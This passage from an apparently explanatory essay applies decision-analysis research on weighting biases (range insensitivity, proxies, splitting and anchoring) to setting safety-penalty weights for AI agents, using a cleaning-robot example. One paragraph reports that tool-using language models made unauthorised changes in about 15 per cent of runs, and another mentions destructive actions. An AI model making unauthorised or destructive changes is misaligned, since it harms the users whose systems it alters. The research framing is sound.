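*An investigation of the range sensitivity of attribute weight* (Lin, 2013) added the analytic hierarchy process (AHP) to the comparison. It used a bottom-up version, in which people evaluate the options before they compare the objectives. Weights from AHP and from direct ratios were both significantly less sensitive to the range than swing and trade-off weights, even though evaluating the options first might seem likely to make people notice the ranges. People apparently still answered a question about importance in general terms after seeing the options. This fits Fischer's explanation well, since the wording of the question made more difference than the information they had already seen.

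Not every study found such a weak response. Monat mentions an experiment by William Goldstein in which students choosing flats changed their weights as the range of rents changed, though Goldstein did not compare the changes with the rule. Still, Riabacke, Danielson and Ekenberg (2012) reviewed the field in *State-of-the-Art Prescriptive Criteria Weight Elicitation* and concluded that no method had yet followed the rule adequately in experiments.

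Swing weighting also depends on people understanding a rather odd question, which an analyst can explain in an interview but a survey may not. *A survey-based priority elicitation protocol for community-based resource allocation decisions* (2025) therefore proposes a procedure for large surveys that simply asks people which options they prefer and is designed to avoid range insensitivity. It also finds that swing weighting may not be suitable for allocating resources in this way. An agent that questions thousands of users through a screen has much the same problem as a survey.

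### When the error changes the decision

In the clumsy-policy example, if an owner adjusts the weight on breakages and keeps the other two in proportion, the implied exchange rate is 1.67 + 3.33 × the index. Applying the published values to this invented case shows roughly what they mean.

| Degree of adjustment | Index | Implied rooms per object | Winning policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1.67 | Fast |
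| Direct ratings (Fischer) | 0.12 | 2.07 | Moderate |
| Mean of von Nitzsch and Weber | 0.34 | 2.80 | Moderate |
| Swing weights (Fischer) | 0.62 | 3.73 | Moderate |
| Trade-off weights (Fischer) | 0.63 to 0.78 | 3.77 to 4.27 | Moderate |
| Full | 1 | 5 | Moderate |

The moderate policy wins at any rate between 2 and 6, so slightly more than a tenth of the required adjustment is enough for it to win. Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt found a similar tolerance for error. Their students' revised weights were little better than guesses, yet the top-ranked option differed from the correct one in only 3 of 40 cases.

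This is reassuring for a person who makes one decision and then discards the weights, but less so for an agent that stores the exchange rate and applies it to policies it learns later. Suppose the robot has recorded a rate of 2.07 rooms per object and later discovers a policy that cleans 59 rooms and breaks 3 objects. At that rate, the new policy is worth about 52.8 rooms and the moderate one about 51.9, so the robot switches. At the owner's real rate of 5, the new policy is worth 44 rooms and the moderate one 46, so the robot should have kept the moderate one.

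Monat describes a case where even a fairly high index leads to the wrong choice. A buyer is choosing between three cars costing $15,900, $16,000 and $16,100. The buyer gives price a weight of 0.7 and fuel economy, performance and style 0.1 each. The cheapest car has the worst fuel economy and style and is at best tied for worst on performance. If the lowest price scores 10 and the highest scores 0, the cheapest car wins easily when the buyer does not adjust the weights. It still wins, by 5.07 to 4.94, when the buyer adjusts them with an index of 0.62. With full adjustment, the most expensive car wins. The danger is greatest when the options hardly differ on an objective that people consider very important, which is often true of safety.

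### Whether people have a range of their own in mind

All these experiments assume that the correct range is the one the experimenter presented. But someone who gives breakages a weight of 0.4 may be thinking of the range that seems normal for cleaning robots. If that range is 0 to 4, the answer is sensible, and the analyst is wrong to apply it to a range of 0 to 12. Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt raised this possibility themselves. They noted that people can usually rank objectives by importance before seeing any options, which suggests that they already have a plausible set of outcomes in mind. If so, their answers should change only when their view of what is plausible changes radically.

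Monat summarises six experiments by Jane Beattie and Jonathan Baron, five of which found no sign that people adjusted their weights to the range of outcomes. The exception used arbitrary scales of leadership and interpersonal skill that participants could not relate to anything they knew. They seem to have relied on the range given in the experiment because they had no range of their own.

If people do answer from a stable range of their own, an analyst should be able to find out what it is and get better weights from it than from an imposed range. Von Nitzsch and Weber tested this by including weights based on an intuitive range, and did not find them better than the weights people gave for the experimental ranges. This counts against the idea that people hold precise weights for a range of their own that analysts merely fail to ask about. Riabacke and colleagues attribute a different explanation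 to von Nitzsch and Weber, which is that people start from a general sense of how important an objective has been in the past, then adjust too little for the present range.

Monat disputes the test, arguing that the intuitive ranges were local because nobody asked participants for the best and worst levels they could think of. The objection is fair, but it does not prove the rival view. Monat also says that the existence of subconscious end points still needs to be confirmed.

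The two explanations lead to different remedies. If the robot's owner has 0 to 4 breakages in mind, the analyst can keep the weights and correct the range. If the owner has only a vague feeling that breakages matter, no range will make 0.4 the right weight. To help tell these cases apart, the analyst can ask whether the owner would give up 10 rooms to avoid 2 breakages. Under the first explanation, the owner should be roughly indifferent to that trade.

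### Local and global ranges

A local range runs from the worst to the best level among the available options. A global range has end points that do not depend on which options are available. For the cars, Monat would ask the buyer to name an excellent price and a terrible one, say $12,000 and $20,000. The three prices then score 5.125, 5 and 4.875 out of 10, close together because the prices differ so little. The most expensive car wins without any adjustment to the importance weights.

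Monat tried the approach on 42 graduate students and staff, using three similar cars priced at $22,900, $23,000 and $23,100. With global ranges and importance weights, everyone's scores put the most expensive car first and the cheapest last. With local ranges and swing weights, the most expensive car still scored highest for 41 people, but the cheapest scored above the middle one for 6. Two-thirds of participants preferred giving importance weights. In a similar experiment with televisions, the second and third options differed between the two methods for nearly a quarter of participants. In an experiment with guitars, the choice of method made little difference, because few people gave price a high swing weight.

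The disagreements over cars came from people who had given the $200 price range a large weight. Their median swing weight for price was 0.33, compared with 0.11 for everyone else. This clearly illustrates range insensitivity, but it is a weaker argument for Monat's remedy, because Monat chose problems where local ranges were likely to do badly and decided in advance that the middle car was better than the cheapest. The middle car cost $100 more, was only slightly better on fuel economy and style, and was no better on performance, so preferring the cheapest car was not obviously a mistake.

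The experiments also changed the range and the weighting question at the same time, so no participant gave swing weights over global ranges. When participants gave their importance weights, Monat told them to disregard the data about the cars, so nothing in the question connected the weight on price to the end points. The "terrible" price ranged from $22,000 to $60,000, so two buyers who both gave price a weight of 0.3 could have meant very different things.

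A global range therefore does not replace the range rule. If the robot's designers permanently fix the breakage range at 0 to 12, the correct weights are still 0.22, 0.67 and 0.11, and an owner who answers 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 still implies 1.67 rooms per object. Fixed end points do mean, though, that once the owner has given the right weights, adding or removing a policy can't change the exchange rate.

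The end points of a scale do not have to cover every possible outcome. If 4 breakages score 0 and no breakages score 1, the clumsy policy's 12 breakages score −2. Monat cites Carlos Bana e Costa and colleagues, who define their scale by a "neutral" level and a "good" one and let options score below 0 or above 100. This works for the robot as long as the twelfth breakage is as bad as the first. Otherwise, the designers have to extend the value curve.

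When the range has to change, calculating new weights is more reliable than interviewing people again. Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt mention a study of nuclear waste disposal by Harry Otway and Ward Edwards in which experts gave weights for ranges that were often much wider than those of the actual sites. Otway and Edwards used the range rule to calculate weights for the narrower ranges, without going back to the experts. This method preserves the exchange rates implied by the first answers, including any mistakes.

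### Rescaled rewards, shifting ranges and missing harms

The participants in these experiments evaluated flats, industrial sites and consumer goods, and none trained an agent. The consequences for agents are inferences from the range rule and from how the participants behaved.

Designers often rescale rewards to keep the numbers a convenient size during training. Dividing the final combined reward by 10 does not change the exchange rate, but dividing each objective's reward by its own range before applying the weights does, because the weights then refer to a local range that changes as the agent learns. Suppose the robot's breakages range from 0 to 12 early in training, from 0 to 4 later, and from 1 to 2 at the end, while rooms always range from 40 to 60. With both weights fixed at 0.4, the exchange rate rises from 1.67 rooms per object to 5 and then to 20, so the robot would be too careless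 at first and too cautious at the end.

*Uses and misuses of multicriteria decision analysis (MCDA) in environmental decision making* (2008) warns that in choices made by people, too, the ranking of the options depends on how the analyst scales the scores if the weights stay constant. Lin likewise concludes that setting weights and scales separately can make the final ranking arbitrary. An agent's designers have an advantage because they know exactly which number they divided each reward by. They can combine the rewards in natural units first, or recalculate the weights whenever the scale changes.

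Shortening the list of policies can also change the ranges. If the designers discard the fast policy and rescale to the remaining two, rooms range from 50 to 56 and breakages from 2 to 1. The careful policy is now best on breakages and worst on rooms, and the moderate policy is the reverse, so with equal weights they tie, whatever the actual numbers are. At the owner's exchange rate, the weight on breakages should be 5 × 1 / 6, or about 0.83, of the weight on rooms, and the moderate policy should win.

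Asking the owner for new weights may not help, because many people will repeat the old ones. A designer who does ask would do better to request a trade-off stated in rooms and objects, since Fischer found trade-off weights at least as sensitive to the range as the alternatives.

Rare and severe harms cause a different problem. If none of the policies shown to the owner ever starts a fire, the range for fires is zero, so the correct local weight is also zero. An owner who follows the range rule will give the agent no reason to avoid fires, and the agent may later discover a faster way of working that sometimes causes them. The designers therefore have to include fires in the range anyway.

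Including fires makes the other weights harder to give accurately. Suppose the owner considers one fire a month as bad as 190 broken objects, or 950 rooms a night. If the range for fires is 0 to 1 a month, the correct weights are 0.95 for fires, 0.02 for rooms, 0.02 for breakages and 0.01 for blocking. If the owner instead gives breakages 0.03 and fires 0.94, the exchange rate rises from 5 rooms per object to 7.5, which is enough to switch the robot from the moderate policy to the careful one.

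A narrow range can lead to the opposite error. If the policies differ in fire risk by only 1 in 1,000 a month, and the owner values risk in proportion to its probability, the correct weight for fires is about 0.02. An owner who thinks of how terrible a fire would be might easily say 0.5. If the other weights are halved to make room, this implies that a fire is as bad as losing 50,000 rooms, more than 50 times the owner's real figure. Designers can avoid both errors by asking about rooms and breakages over their everyday ranges, and asking separately how many broken objects would be as bad as one fire. They can then calculate the weights from the answers.

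## How naming and dividing the safety objectives changes their weight

So far, the robot's owner has been weighing broken objects, which are easy to count and matter to the owner. Designers often can't ask about harm this directly, because they may not know in advance what an agent could damage or may be unable to measure the damage during training. They then choose a measurable stand-in for harm, name it, and decide how many separate objectives to list it as. Each of these choices can change how much weight people give the stand-in.

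### Measures that stand in for harm

One way to avoid listing every possible harm is to penalise the agent for changing the world more than it has to. At each step the agent receives

task reward − β × d

where d measures how far its actions have moved the world from a baseline, such as the state that would have resulted if it had done nothing, and β sets how heavily the change counts.

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, calculate d from the states that the agent can still bring about. For each possible state x of the world, R(x) is a number from 0 to 1 that is higher the sooner the agent could reach x. With N states in all, the penalty is the average loss of reachability:

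d = (1/N) Σ max(R_baseline(x) − R_now(x), 0)

An agent that breaks a vase can no longer reach any state in which the vase is whole, so d rises.

*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) replaces the states with a set of auxiliary goals and penalises an action for raising or lowering the agent's ability to pursue them. The goals need not resemble anything people want, since as few as five randomly generated ones were enough in small grid worlds. A third proposal, *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020), rewards the agent for remaining able to carry out tasks that someone might set it later. It counts only tasks that would have been possible under the baseline, because otherwise the agent would have a reason to take food away from a person about to eat it.

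All three proposals need a weight, but none of them sets it by asking people. In the reachability experiments, Krakovna and colleagues tried eight values of β between 0.1 and 300 and kept the one that did best on a hidden score representing the designer's true preferences. Turner and colleagues loosely describe their weight as the designer's belief about how wrong the task reward might be. The future-task experiments used the highest weight at which the agent could still complete its task. Researchers can write down the right trade-off for a toy world, but the robot's owner would have to supply it in practice, and few owners could say how many rooms they would give up to avoid a fall of 0.01 in average reachability.

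The average also adds weights of its own, because it counts every state equally. A world with only a vase, whole or broken, and a door, working or permanently jammed, has four states. Breaking the vase puts two of them out of reach, and so does jamming the door, so each gets a penalty of 0.5 if we ignore how long it takes to reach a state. If the designers also record which of ten places the whole vase is standing in, the world has 22 states. Breaking the vase now rules out 20 of them, for a penalty of 0.91, while jamming the door rules out 11, for the same 0.5 as before. The penalty for breaking the vase rose only because the designers described the vase in more detail. Krakovna and colleagues acknowledge that people value some states much more than others, and suggest learning weights for the states from human feedback.

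For language models that use software tools, researchers tend to use simpler measures than reachability. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) counts unauthorised changes in simulated office work. Across 201 tasks and 11 models, they occurred in 15.2 per cent of all runs and in 12.8 per cent of the runs that achieved the user's goal. *RLVP* (2026) penalises particular actions that a program can check, which led to a sixth as many destructive actions as training on outcomes alone. These measures are closer than reachability to what users mind, but an unauthorised change can be as serious as a lost contract or as minor as a stray comma.

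### When people weigh a stand-in

Fischer, Damodaran and colleagues (1987), in *Preferences for Proxy Attributes*, tested how well people weigh a proxy, or indirect measure. Each participant answered two sets of questions about pollution policies. One set described outcomes by the cost of pollution control and the illness that pollution caused, and the other by cost and the level of emissions, a proxy for illness. A participant's answers about illness, together with the link between emissions and illness, determine how much weight emissions should get. Nearly everyone gave emissions more weight than that, enough to cause substantial losses in simulated policy decisions.

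Fischer and colleagues compared three explanations. People might treat an emissions level as if its most likely consequence were certain, or as if the worst would happen. Or they might rely on a general attitude to how much pollution matters compared with money. The results strongly favoured the general attitude, which also seems to explain range insensitivity.

Suppose the robot cannot tell when it has broken something, so its designers count bumps instead. Bumps range from 0 to 20 a month, and one in ten breaks an object. Ending all bumps would save 2 objects, which the owner values as much as cleaning 10 rooms. But an owner who feels that damage matters as much as cleaning might give the full range of bumps the same weight as the full range of 20 rooms. Each bump then counts as much as one room, and the robot will give up 10 rooms for every object it saves, twice as many as the owner wants.

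Whether people would also overweight reachability is uncertain. Emissions already have a bad name, whereas most people have no attitude to reachability at all.

*Using Attributes to Predict Objectives in Preference Models* explores a way round the problem for people who receive a ready-made list of measures. They work out which objectives lie behind the measures, build a model that predicts each objective from them, and state preferences only about the objectives. For the robot, engineers would estimate that one bump in ten breaks something, and the owner would say only how much weight to give a broken object. This suits agents well because engineers can check the breakage rate against records, but only the owner can supply the weight.

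An objective's name may affect its weight even when the objective measures the right quantity. Marttunen, Belton and Lienert (2018), in *Are objectives hierarchy related biases observed in practice?*, collected weights from 61 applied decision analyses, mostly about water and energy. In analyses with both environmental and economic main objectives, the mean weight was 0.38 for the environmental objective and 0.22 for the economic one, and the environmental objective had the larger weight in 77 per cent of 124 sets of weights. In a wind-farm case, one stakeholder gave a one-point difference in public acceptance, on a scale from 1 to 10, seven times the weight of a €117 million difference in investment costs.

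These may have been people's considered priorities. Many participants took part because they cared about the environment, and few of them would have had to pay. But Marttunen and colleagues cite earlier writers who suspect that people give weight to environmental and social objectives because they sound morally superior, particularly when nobody spells out the consequences. A designer who labels an objective "safety" runs the same risk, so "objects broken per month" is a better label.

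### Dividing one objective into several

Concrete labels make the list of objectives longer. For example, "objects broken" might become "staff belongings broken" and "office equipment broken". If these two objectives cover exactly the same breakages as the original, their weights should add up to the original weight. Splitting bias is the tendency to give an objective more total weight because it is presented as several parts.

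In *The Effects of Splitting Attributes on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurement*, Weber, Eisenführ and von Winterfeldt (1988) had people weight three objectives that were described with three, four, five or six attributes. Objectives described in more detail received significantly more weight. The effect appeared with several weighting techniques, though somewhat less with those that infer weights from judgements of whole options. Weber and colleagues attribute it to attention, since an attribute listed separately comes to mind more easily.

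The weights also depend on how the analyst uses the list. Analysts often arrange objectives in a value tree, with broad objectives at the top and their parts below. In non-hierarchical weighting, people compare all the lowest-level items at once, and a broad objective's weight is the sum of its parts' weights. In hierarchical weighting, people first divide the weight among the broad objectives, then split each share among that objective's parts. If the robot's owner gives side effects a weight of 0.6 and assigns two-thirds of that to breakages, breakages get 0.4. Most evidence of splitting bias comes from non-hierarchical weighting.

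Jacobi and Hobbs (2007), in *Quantifying and Mitigating the Splitting Bias and Other Value Tree-Induced Weighting Biases*, asked employees of an electric utility to weight environmental and economic aspects of plans for expanding the power system. Each employee did so both ways. Jacobi and Hobbs explain the differences with an anchoring model, in which people start by giving every item in a group the same weight, then adjust towards their real views but stop too soon. The employees' answers supported this model. It predicts splitting bias because an objective split into two items starts with two equal shares.

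### The robot with a longer list

A simple version of this model is enough to change the robot's policy. Suppose that the owner always stops exactly halfway between equal weights and the true ones. With n items on the list,

stated weight = ½ × true weight + ½ × 1/n

The halfway point is an assumption chosen for easy arithmetic. With three objectives, the true weights of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 become about 0.37 for rooms, 0.37 for breakages and 0.27 for blocking. The weights for rooms and breakages are too low by the same amount, so the exchange rate is still 5 rooms per object.

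Now the designers split breakages into staff belongings and office equipment. Each part ranges from 0 to 2 objects a month and has a true weight of 0.2. The list has four items, so equal weights are 0.25. The owner gives each part 0.225, which makes 0.45 for breakages, and gives rooms 0.325. The exchange rate becomes

5 × 0.45 / 0.325 = 6.9 rooms per object

The careful policy beats the moderate one at any rate above 6, so the robot now cleans 50 rooms a night instead of 56.

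| Items on the list | Weight on rooms | Total weight on breakages | Rooms per object | Winning policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rooms, breakages, blocking | 0.37 | 0.37 | 5.0 | Moderate |
| Breakages in two parts | 0.33 | 0.45 | 6.9 | Careful |
| Breakages in four parts | 0.28 | 0.53 | 9.4 | Careful |
| Rooms in two parts, breakages whole | 0.45 | 0.33 | 3.6 | Moderate |

The further an owner adjusts from equal weights towards the true ones, the smaller the mistake. When breakages are split into two parts, the owner still chooses the moderate policy if the adjustment covers more than about 71 per cent of that distance.

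If the model is right, asking twice also lets us correct the error. When the list grew from three items to four, the stated weight on rooms fell by 0.042, from 0.367 to 0.325. The owner's real opinion of rooms did not change, so the whole drop must come from the equal share, which fell by 0.083, from 0.333 to 0.25. The stated weight fell half as much as the equal share, so it must be half the equal share plus half the true weight. Subtracting half of 0.333 from 0.367 leaves 0.2, so the true weight is 0.4. Jacobi and Hobbs likewise used their model to estimate corrected weights, then examined how the corrections affected the ranking of the plans and how much value was lost by using the uncorrected weights.

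### What instruction and training achieved

Warning people about splitting bias does not always prevent it, so their weights may still need correction. Hämäläinen and Alaja (2008), in *The threat of weighting biases in environmental decision analysis*, tested whether instruction and training could remove the bias in a real case of lake and river regulation. Local residents and university students weighted the objectives using value trees with different structures. Most students avoided the bias, but nearly all the residents showed it. The total weight of an objective grew in proportion to the number of its parts, which is about as strong as the bias could be. If splitting breakages in two doubled their weight relative to rooms, the robot's exchange rate would rise from 5 to 10.

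The students may have succeeded without understanding their preferences better. Marttunen and colleagues report that Hämäläinen and Alaja noticed some students treating the experiment as a calculation exercise, with the aim of making the bias small. A student could do this by remembering the first weight and dividing it between the parts. The residents were more like an agent's users, because they had a stake in the result and no particular training in numbers.

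Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen ran another training experiment, modelled on the original studies of splitting bias and range insensitivity. Participants who knew more about the method showed less bias, but the groups were small and Pöyhönen calls the findings "very preliminary". Training might therefore help a building manager who sets up one robot with an analyst present, but there is little reason to expect as much from a paragraph of instructions on a settings screen.

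### What averages hide

Many of the early experiments reported average weights for groups. Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen (1998) object in *Notes on the Weighting Biases in Value Trees* that averages do not describe individuals and tend towards even weights. If one owner gives rooms a weight of 0.8 and breakages 0.2, and another does the opposite, the average is 0.5 each, which neither owner chose.

Pöyhönen gives an example from a later experiment that divided one objective into two parts and another into four. On average, the weight of the objective with four parts rose from 0.53 to 0.64 when it was divided. But one participant gave it 0.77 before and 0.79 after, which is hardly a bias.

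The objection limits what the early results show but does not overturn them. If everyone's total stayed the same after a split, the average would too, so a rise in the average for the same people means at least some of them gave the objective more weight. The rise does not show how many did, or whether others gave it less.

Pöyhönen, Vrolijk and Hämäläinen (2001), in *Behavioral and procedural consequences of structural variation in value trees*, found that, for individuals, dividing an objective could raise or lower its weight, and could even change which objective came first. They suggest that this happens because people's numbers mainly reflect the order of the objectives, and the weights are then forced to sum to 1.

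The halfway model cannot predict a fall in weight, because two lines out of four are a bigger share than one out of three. Applying the same correction to every user would therefore make some users' weights less accurate. A correction has to use each user's own answers to at least two versions of the list, and a weight that moves in the opposite direction from the model's prediction is a sign that the model does not fit that user.

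### Lopsided trees in applied work

Most of this evidence comes from experiments in which the answers had no real consequences. Marttunen and colleagues looked for similar patterns in practice, using 61 cases from 25 countries with 230 sets of weights. Hierarchical weighting was the norm, and only one article reported non-hierarchical weighting, so they could not test splitting bias in its usual form. They tested what happens when one branch of a tree has more parts than another.

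In 23 cases with lopsided trees, Marttunen and colleagues compared the average weight of an item in the smallest branch with that of an item in the largest. The average was higher in the smallest branch in 71 per cent of 103 sets of weights. In about a third of the sets, the two branches had roughly equal totals, so if the largest branch had four times as many items, each got on average about a quarter of the weight of an item in the smallest. In 17 of 20 sets where the heaviest item was outside the heaviest branch, that item was in the smallest branch.

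They call this asymmetry bias. It lowers the weight of the items that the designer has described in most detail, whereas splitting bias raises it. Both could come from the same habit of starting with equal shares. When people weigh all the items at once, each extra item brings an extra share, but when they weigh the branches first, each branch gets one share to divide among its items, however many there are.

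The pattern does not prove a mistake. An analyst may leave a branch small because it contains one thing that matters a lot, and nobody can compare the published weights with what the participants wanted. Most of the cases also reported averages over a group or over all participants, which are open to the objection about individuals.

The study found no support for equalising bias, a tendency to give all objectives the same weight. Among 96 sets of weights for main objectives, the lowest weight averaged 0.15 and the highest 0.43, and the weights were close to equal in only 5 per cent of the sets. The lowest weight was more than three-quarters of the highest in only 5 of 55 sets where the main objectives were economic, social and environmental, a division that might seem to encourage equal weights.

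This shows that people in such projects don't simply divide the weight evenly, but they may still be pulled partly towards equality. The test was for nearly equal weights, and the anchoring model predicts only that weights will be closer together than they should be. If someone's true weights were 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, for example, the halfway model would turn them into about 0.52, 0.27 and 0.22, which are far from equal but still badly wrong.

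The heaviest item also weighed less in long lists, averaging 0.18 in trees with more than 15 lowest-level items, compared with 0.4 in trees with five or fewer. In three cases with 17 to 27 items, the five to eight lightest items together weighed as much as the heaviest one. Marttunen and colleagues recommend looking for ways to simplify any list of more than 15 items.

### One task beside many side effects

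A safe agent's list of objectives is lopsided almost by definition, with one task, which the designers may see no reason to divide, and a growing number of side effects. None of the experiments on splitting involved such an agent, but the halfway model gives an idea of what to expect.

Suppose an agent has one task with a true weight of 0.4 and nine side effects that share the other 0.6, so the side effects should weigh 1.5 times as much as the task. If users weigh all ten items at once, they give the task 0.25 and the side effects 0.75. The ratio doubles to 3, so to avoid each harm the agent gives up, on average, twice as much task success as users want. If users first divide the weight between "the task" and "side effects", they give the task 0.45 and the side effects 0.55. The ratio is then only 1.2, and the agent is somewhat too careless about side effects. The cleaning robot shows the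 same reversal. With a separate branch for breakages and blocking, its exchange rate is 3.6 rooms per object, and splitting breakages inside that branch raises it only to 4.1.

Too much caution can keep an agent from completing its task, though some designers might accept it as the safer error. Turner and colleagues found that once the weight on their penalty exceeded 1, the agent never reached its goal. Extra weight on one side effect also takes some weight away from the others. Suppose the designers keep breakages as one objective but divide blocking into five: lifts, stairs, corridors, kitchens and exits. Under the halfway model, blocking then weighs 0.46 and breakages 0.27. The owner considers ending all breakages twice as valuable as ending all blocking, but the robot would give blocking about 1.7 times the weight of breakages.

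The same problem can arise when experts set penalties directly. In *Autonomous Agents and Policy Compliance* (2025), domain experts and ethics specialists assign penalties to an agent's possible violations, for example from 1 to 3, with 3 for grave ones. If the agent adds up its penalties, breaking three rules about the same minor harm counts as much as one grave violation. The total may be poor even if the experts rated every rule sensibly, because it also depends on how many rules there are, and whoever wrote the rules decided that.

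Hämäläinen and Alaja discuss balancing the tree's structure as a remedy. If the robot's breakages are divided in two, for example, the designers could also divide rooms into offices and meeting rooms, which brings the exchange rate in the halfway model back to 5. But with nine side effects, the designers would have to invent distinctions within the task that nobody cares about. It would be easier to merge side effects that users mind equally per unit, such as the two kinds of breakage, and keep the detailed categories for the engineers who measure them.

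If the list of objectives has to stay long, the designers can have users weigh it both all at once and branch by branch, since the two methods tend to err in opposite directions. They can then convert both sets of weights into natural units and show users the difference. For example, if the two sets work out to giving up 6.9 rooms and 4.1 rooms to save an object, an owner can judge between those figures much more easily than they can say how important breakages are.

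## Inconsistent answers, and what the inconsistency shows

An owner whose answers imply 6.9 rooms per object in one format and 4.1 in another has contradicted themselves, probably without noticing. People who state preferences often do this, in four main ways:

- Random variation: the owner says 5 rooms per object on Monday and 6 on Thursday, in reply to exactly the same question.
- Ratios that do not multiply out: two of the owner's answers together imply a third, and the owner gives a different one.
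- Differences between procedures: swing weighting leads to one exchange rate and the trade-off procedure to another.
- Differences between choosing and stating a number: the owner states a rate of 5 rooms per object, then picks the careful policy over the moderate one, which makes sense only at a rate above 6.

Asking more questions reduces the effect of random variation, because errors in opposite directions tend to cancel, but it does not correct for a procedure that shifts everyone's answers in the same direction.

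### Ratios that do not multiply out

Suppose the owner compares the full ranges of the objectives in pairs and gives the conflicting answers from the best-worst example: 1 for rooms to breakages, 2 for breakages to blocking, and 4 for rooms to blocking. The first two answers imply that the third should be 2. For any three objectives a, b and c, consistent answers satisfy

w_a / w_c = (w_a / w_b) × (w_b / w_c)

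Any two of the owner's answers are enough to calculate weights, and the result depends on which two the analyst keeps.

| Answers used | Rooms | Breakages | Blocking | Rooms per object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rooms to breakages, breakages to blocking | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 5.0 |
| Rooms to breakages, rooms to blocking | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.11 | 5.0 |
| Breakages to blocking, rooms to blocking | 0.57 | 0.29 | 0.14 | 2.5 |
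| All three, by eigenvector | 0.47 | 0.38 | 0.15 | 4.0 |
| All three, by the best-worst method | 0.51 | 0.35 | 0.14 | 3.4 |

The moderate policy is best in every row, but a policy that cleans 59 rooms and breaks 3 objects would be better at any rate below 3. An analyst who asks only the minimum number of questions will not discover that the answers conflict.

Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen asked about every pair of objectives, both in the analytic hierarchy process (AHP) and in the trade-off procedure. They scored inconsistency from 0, for fully consistent answers, to 1, for answers so contradictory that they don't constrain the weights at all. For trade-off answers, the average was 0.15 with three objectives, 0.22 with four and 0.29 with five. On AHP's usual 1-to-9 scale, it rose from about 0.2 to between 0.34 and 0.39. Some of this increase may be arithmetic. In any group of three objectives,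 two of the ratios should multiply to give the third. Three objectives form only one such group and five form ten, so equally careful answers have more chances to contradict each other.

Perfect consistency was not a good sign either. Of the 373 people who completed the trade-off questions, 36 were perfectly consistent, and all 36 had said that every objective was equally important. Another 35 gave an answer that few people can have meant, because it implied that an objective had zero weight. One such answer would be that a job with the highest salary and the worst career prospects is no better than one with the worst of both.

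### The same people under five procedures

These results come from an internet experiment with 407 people, mostly students. Each participant thought of three jobs relevant to their own situation, picked two to five objectives, and rated each job on those objectives. They then weighted the objectives using AHP, direct rating, SMART, swing weighting and the trade-off procedure, in random order.

The same job came first under all five procedures for 281 people (69 per cent), and all three jobs kept the same order for 56 per cent. This agreement is encouraging, although a job that is better on most objectives will come first under almost any weights. Schoemaker and Waid (1982), in *An Experimental Comparison of Different Approaches to Determining Weights*, also found that different procedures ranked the options similarly despite producing different weights.

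In the internet experiment, the ratio between the weights of the two most important objectives averaged between 1.2 and 1.6 under direct rating, swing weighting and the trade-off procedure. It was somewhat higher under SMART and almost 4 under AHP with the usual scale. If the robot's owner ranked breakages first and rooms second, one broken object would count as much as 7 rooms at a ratio of 1.4 and 19 rooms at a ratio of 3.8. Participants saw the final scores of their jobs under each procedure, without knowing which was which, and were about equally satisfied with all the results. An owner's approval of the result is therefore weak evidence that the weights are right.

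In SMART, 44 per cent of participants gave only multiples of ten, and in swing weighting 62 per cent did. Hardly anyone went above 100 in SMART or below 10 in swing weighting, so the largest ratio was rarely more than 10 to 1. Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen note that people choosing their own objectives may simply have left out the trivial ones. But if people keep to such ratios out of habit, the habit would badly distort the weights of severe harms. An owner who considers one fire as bad as 190 broken objects should give the fire range almost 50 times the weight of the breakage range.

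The experiment also tested whether displaying the ranges changes the weights. Some of the people using AHP saw the worst and best level of each objective in the question and others did not, but the two groups' weights did not differ. This is only weak evidence against the advice to show people the ranges, because all participants dealt with the ranges at the start and saw them in the other four procedures. Those who did not see them in AHP could still have had them in mind, or everyone could equally have ignored them. The experimenters also never changed a range while keeping the rest of the problem the same, so the result doesn't measure range insensitivity.

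The whole experiment had other limits. Many participants took part because an instructor told them to, and nobody supervised them. To answer the trade-off questions, they had to imagine intermediate levels of things like job security, which some found difficult. Unlike in an interview, participants could not revise their answers after finishing a procedure.

In *Comparison of Weighting Judgments in Multiattribute Utility Measurement*, Borcherding, Eppel and von Winterfeldt (1991) had 200 people weight the objectives for choosing a nuclear waste site in the United States. They used ratio judgements, swing weighting, the trade-off procedure and pricing out, in which people state how much money an improvement is worth. The trade-off answers were the least consistent with each other. Ratio judgements and swing weighting were each fairly consistent, and they agreed fairly well with each other.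 Pricing out produced weights unlike those from the other procedures, but they were the closest to the weights given by managers at the Department of Energy.

So two procedures can agree with each other while both differ from an outside standard. The managers' judgments are a debatable standard, though, because a participant could sincerely disagree with them about nuclear waste. Borcherding and colleagues recommend keeping the trade-off procedure, with an analyst helping people resolve contradictions as they go, and using pricing out alongside it.

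### Anchoring on the worst level

Some disagreements between procedures have a predictable direction, and anchoring is one possible cause. *Anchoring Bias in Value Function Elicitation Within Multiattribute Value Theory* (Sun, Kroesen and Rezaei, 2025) describes a classic demonstration in which people had five seconds to estimate a product. The median estimate was 2,250 among those who saw 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 and 512 among those who saw the same numbers in ascending order. The correct answer is 40,320. In the paper's own study of 320 participants, an analyst's suggested starting point also shifted the value functions people gave for a single objective.

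In SMART, people start from 10 points and adjust upwards, while in swing weighting they start from 100 and adjust downwards. People who adjust too little give the important objectives too few points in SMART and the less important ones too many in swing weighting. Both errors bring the weights closer together. In earlier work, Rezaei found this pattern under both procedures in a task where the correct weights were known.

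In the trade-off procedure, the answer depends on which objective people adjust. Suppose the robot's owner always stops after four-fifths of the correct adjustment. The analyst first asks how many rooms above 40 would be worth as much as 2 fewer breakages. The correct answer is 10, but the owner says 8, which implies 4 rooms per object. The analyst then asks how far breakages would have to fall from 4 a month to be worth as much as 10 extra rooms. The correct answer is 2, but the owner says 1.6, which implies 10 / 1.6 = 6.25 rooms per object. In each case, the objective that the owner adjusts looks too valuable because the owner stops at too small an improvement. The moderate policy wins at 4 rooms per object, but the careful policy wins at 6.25.

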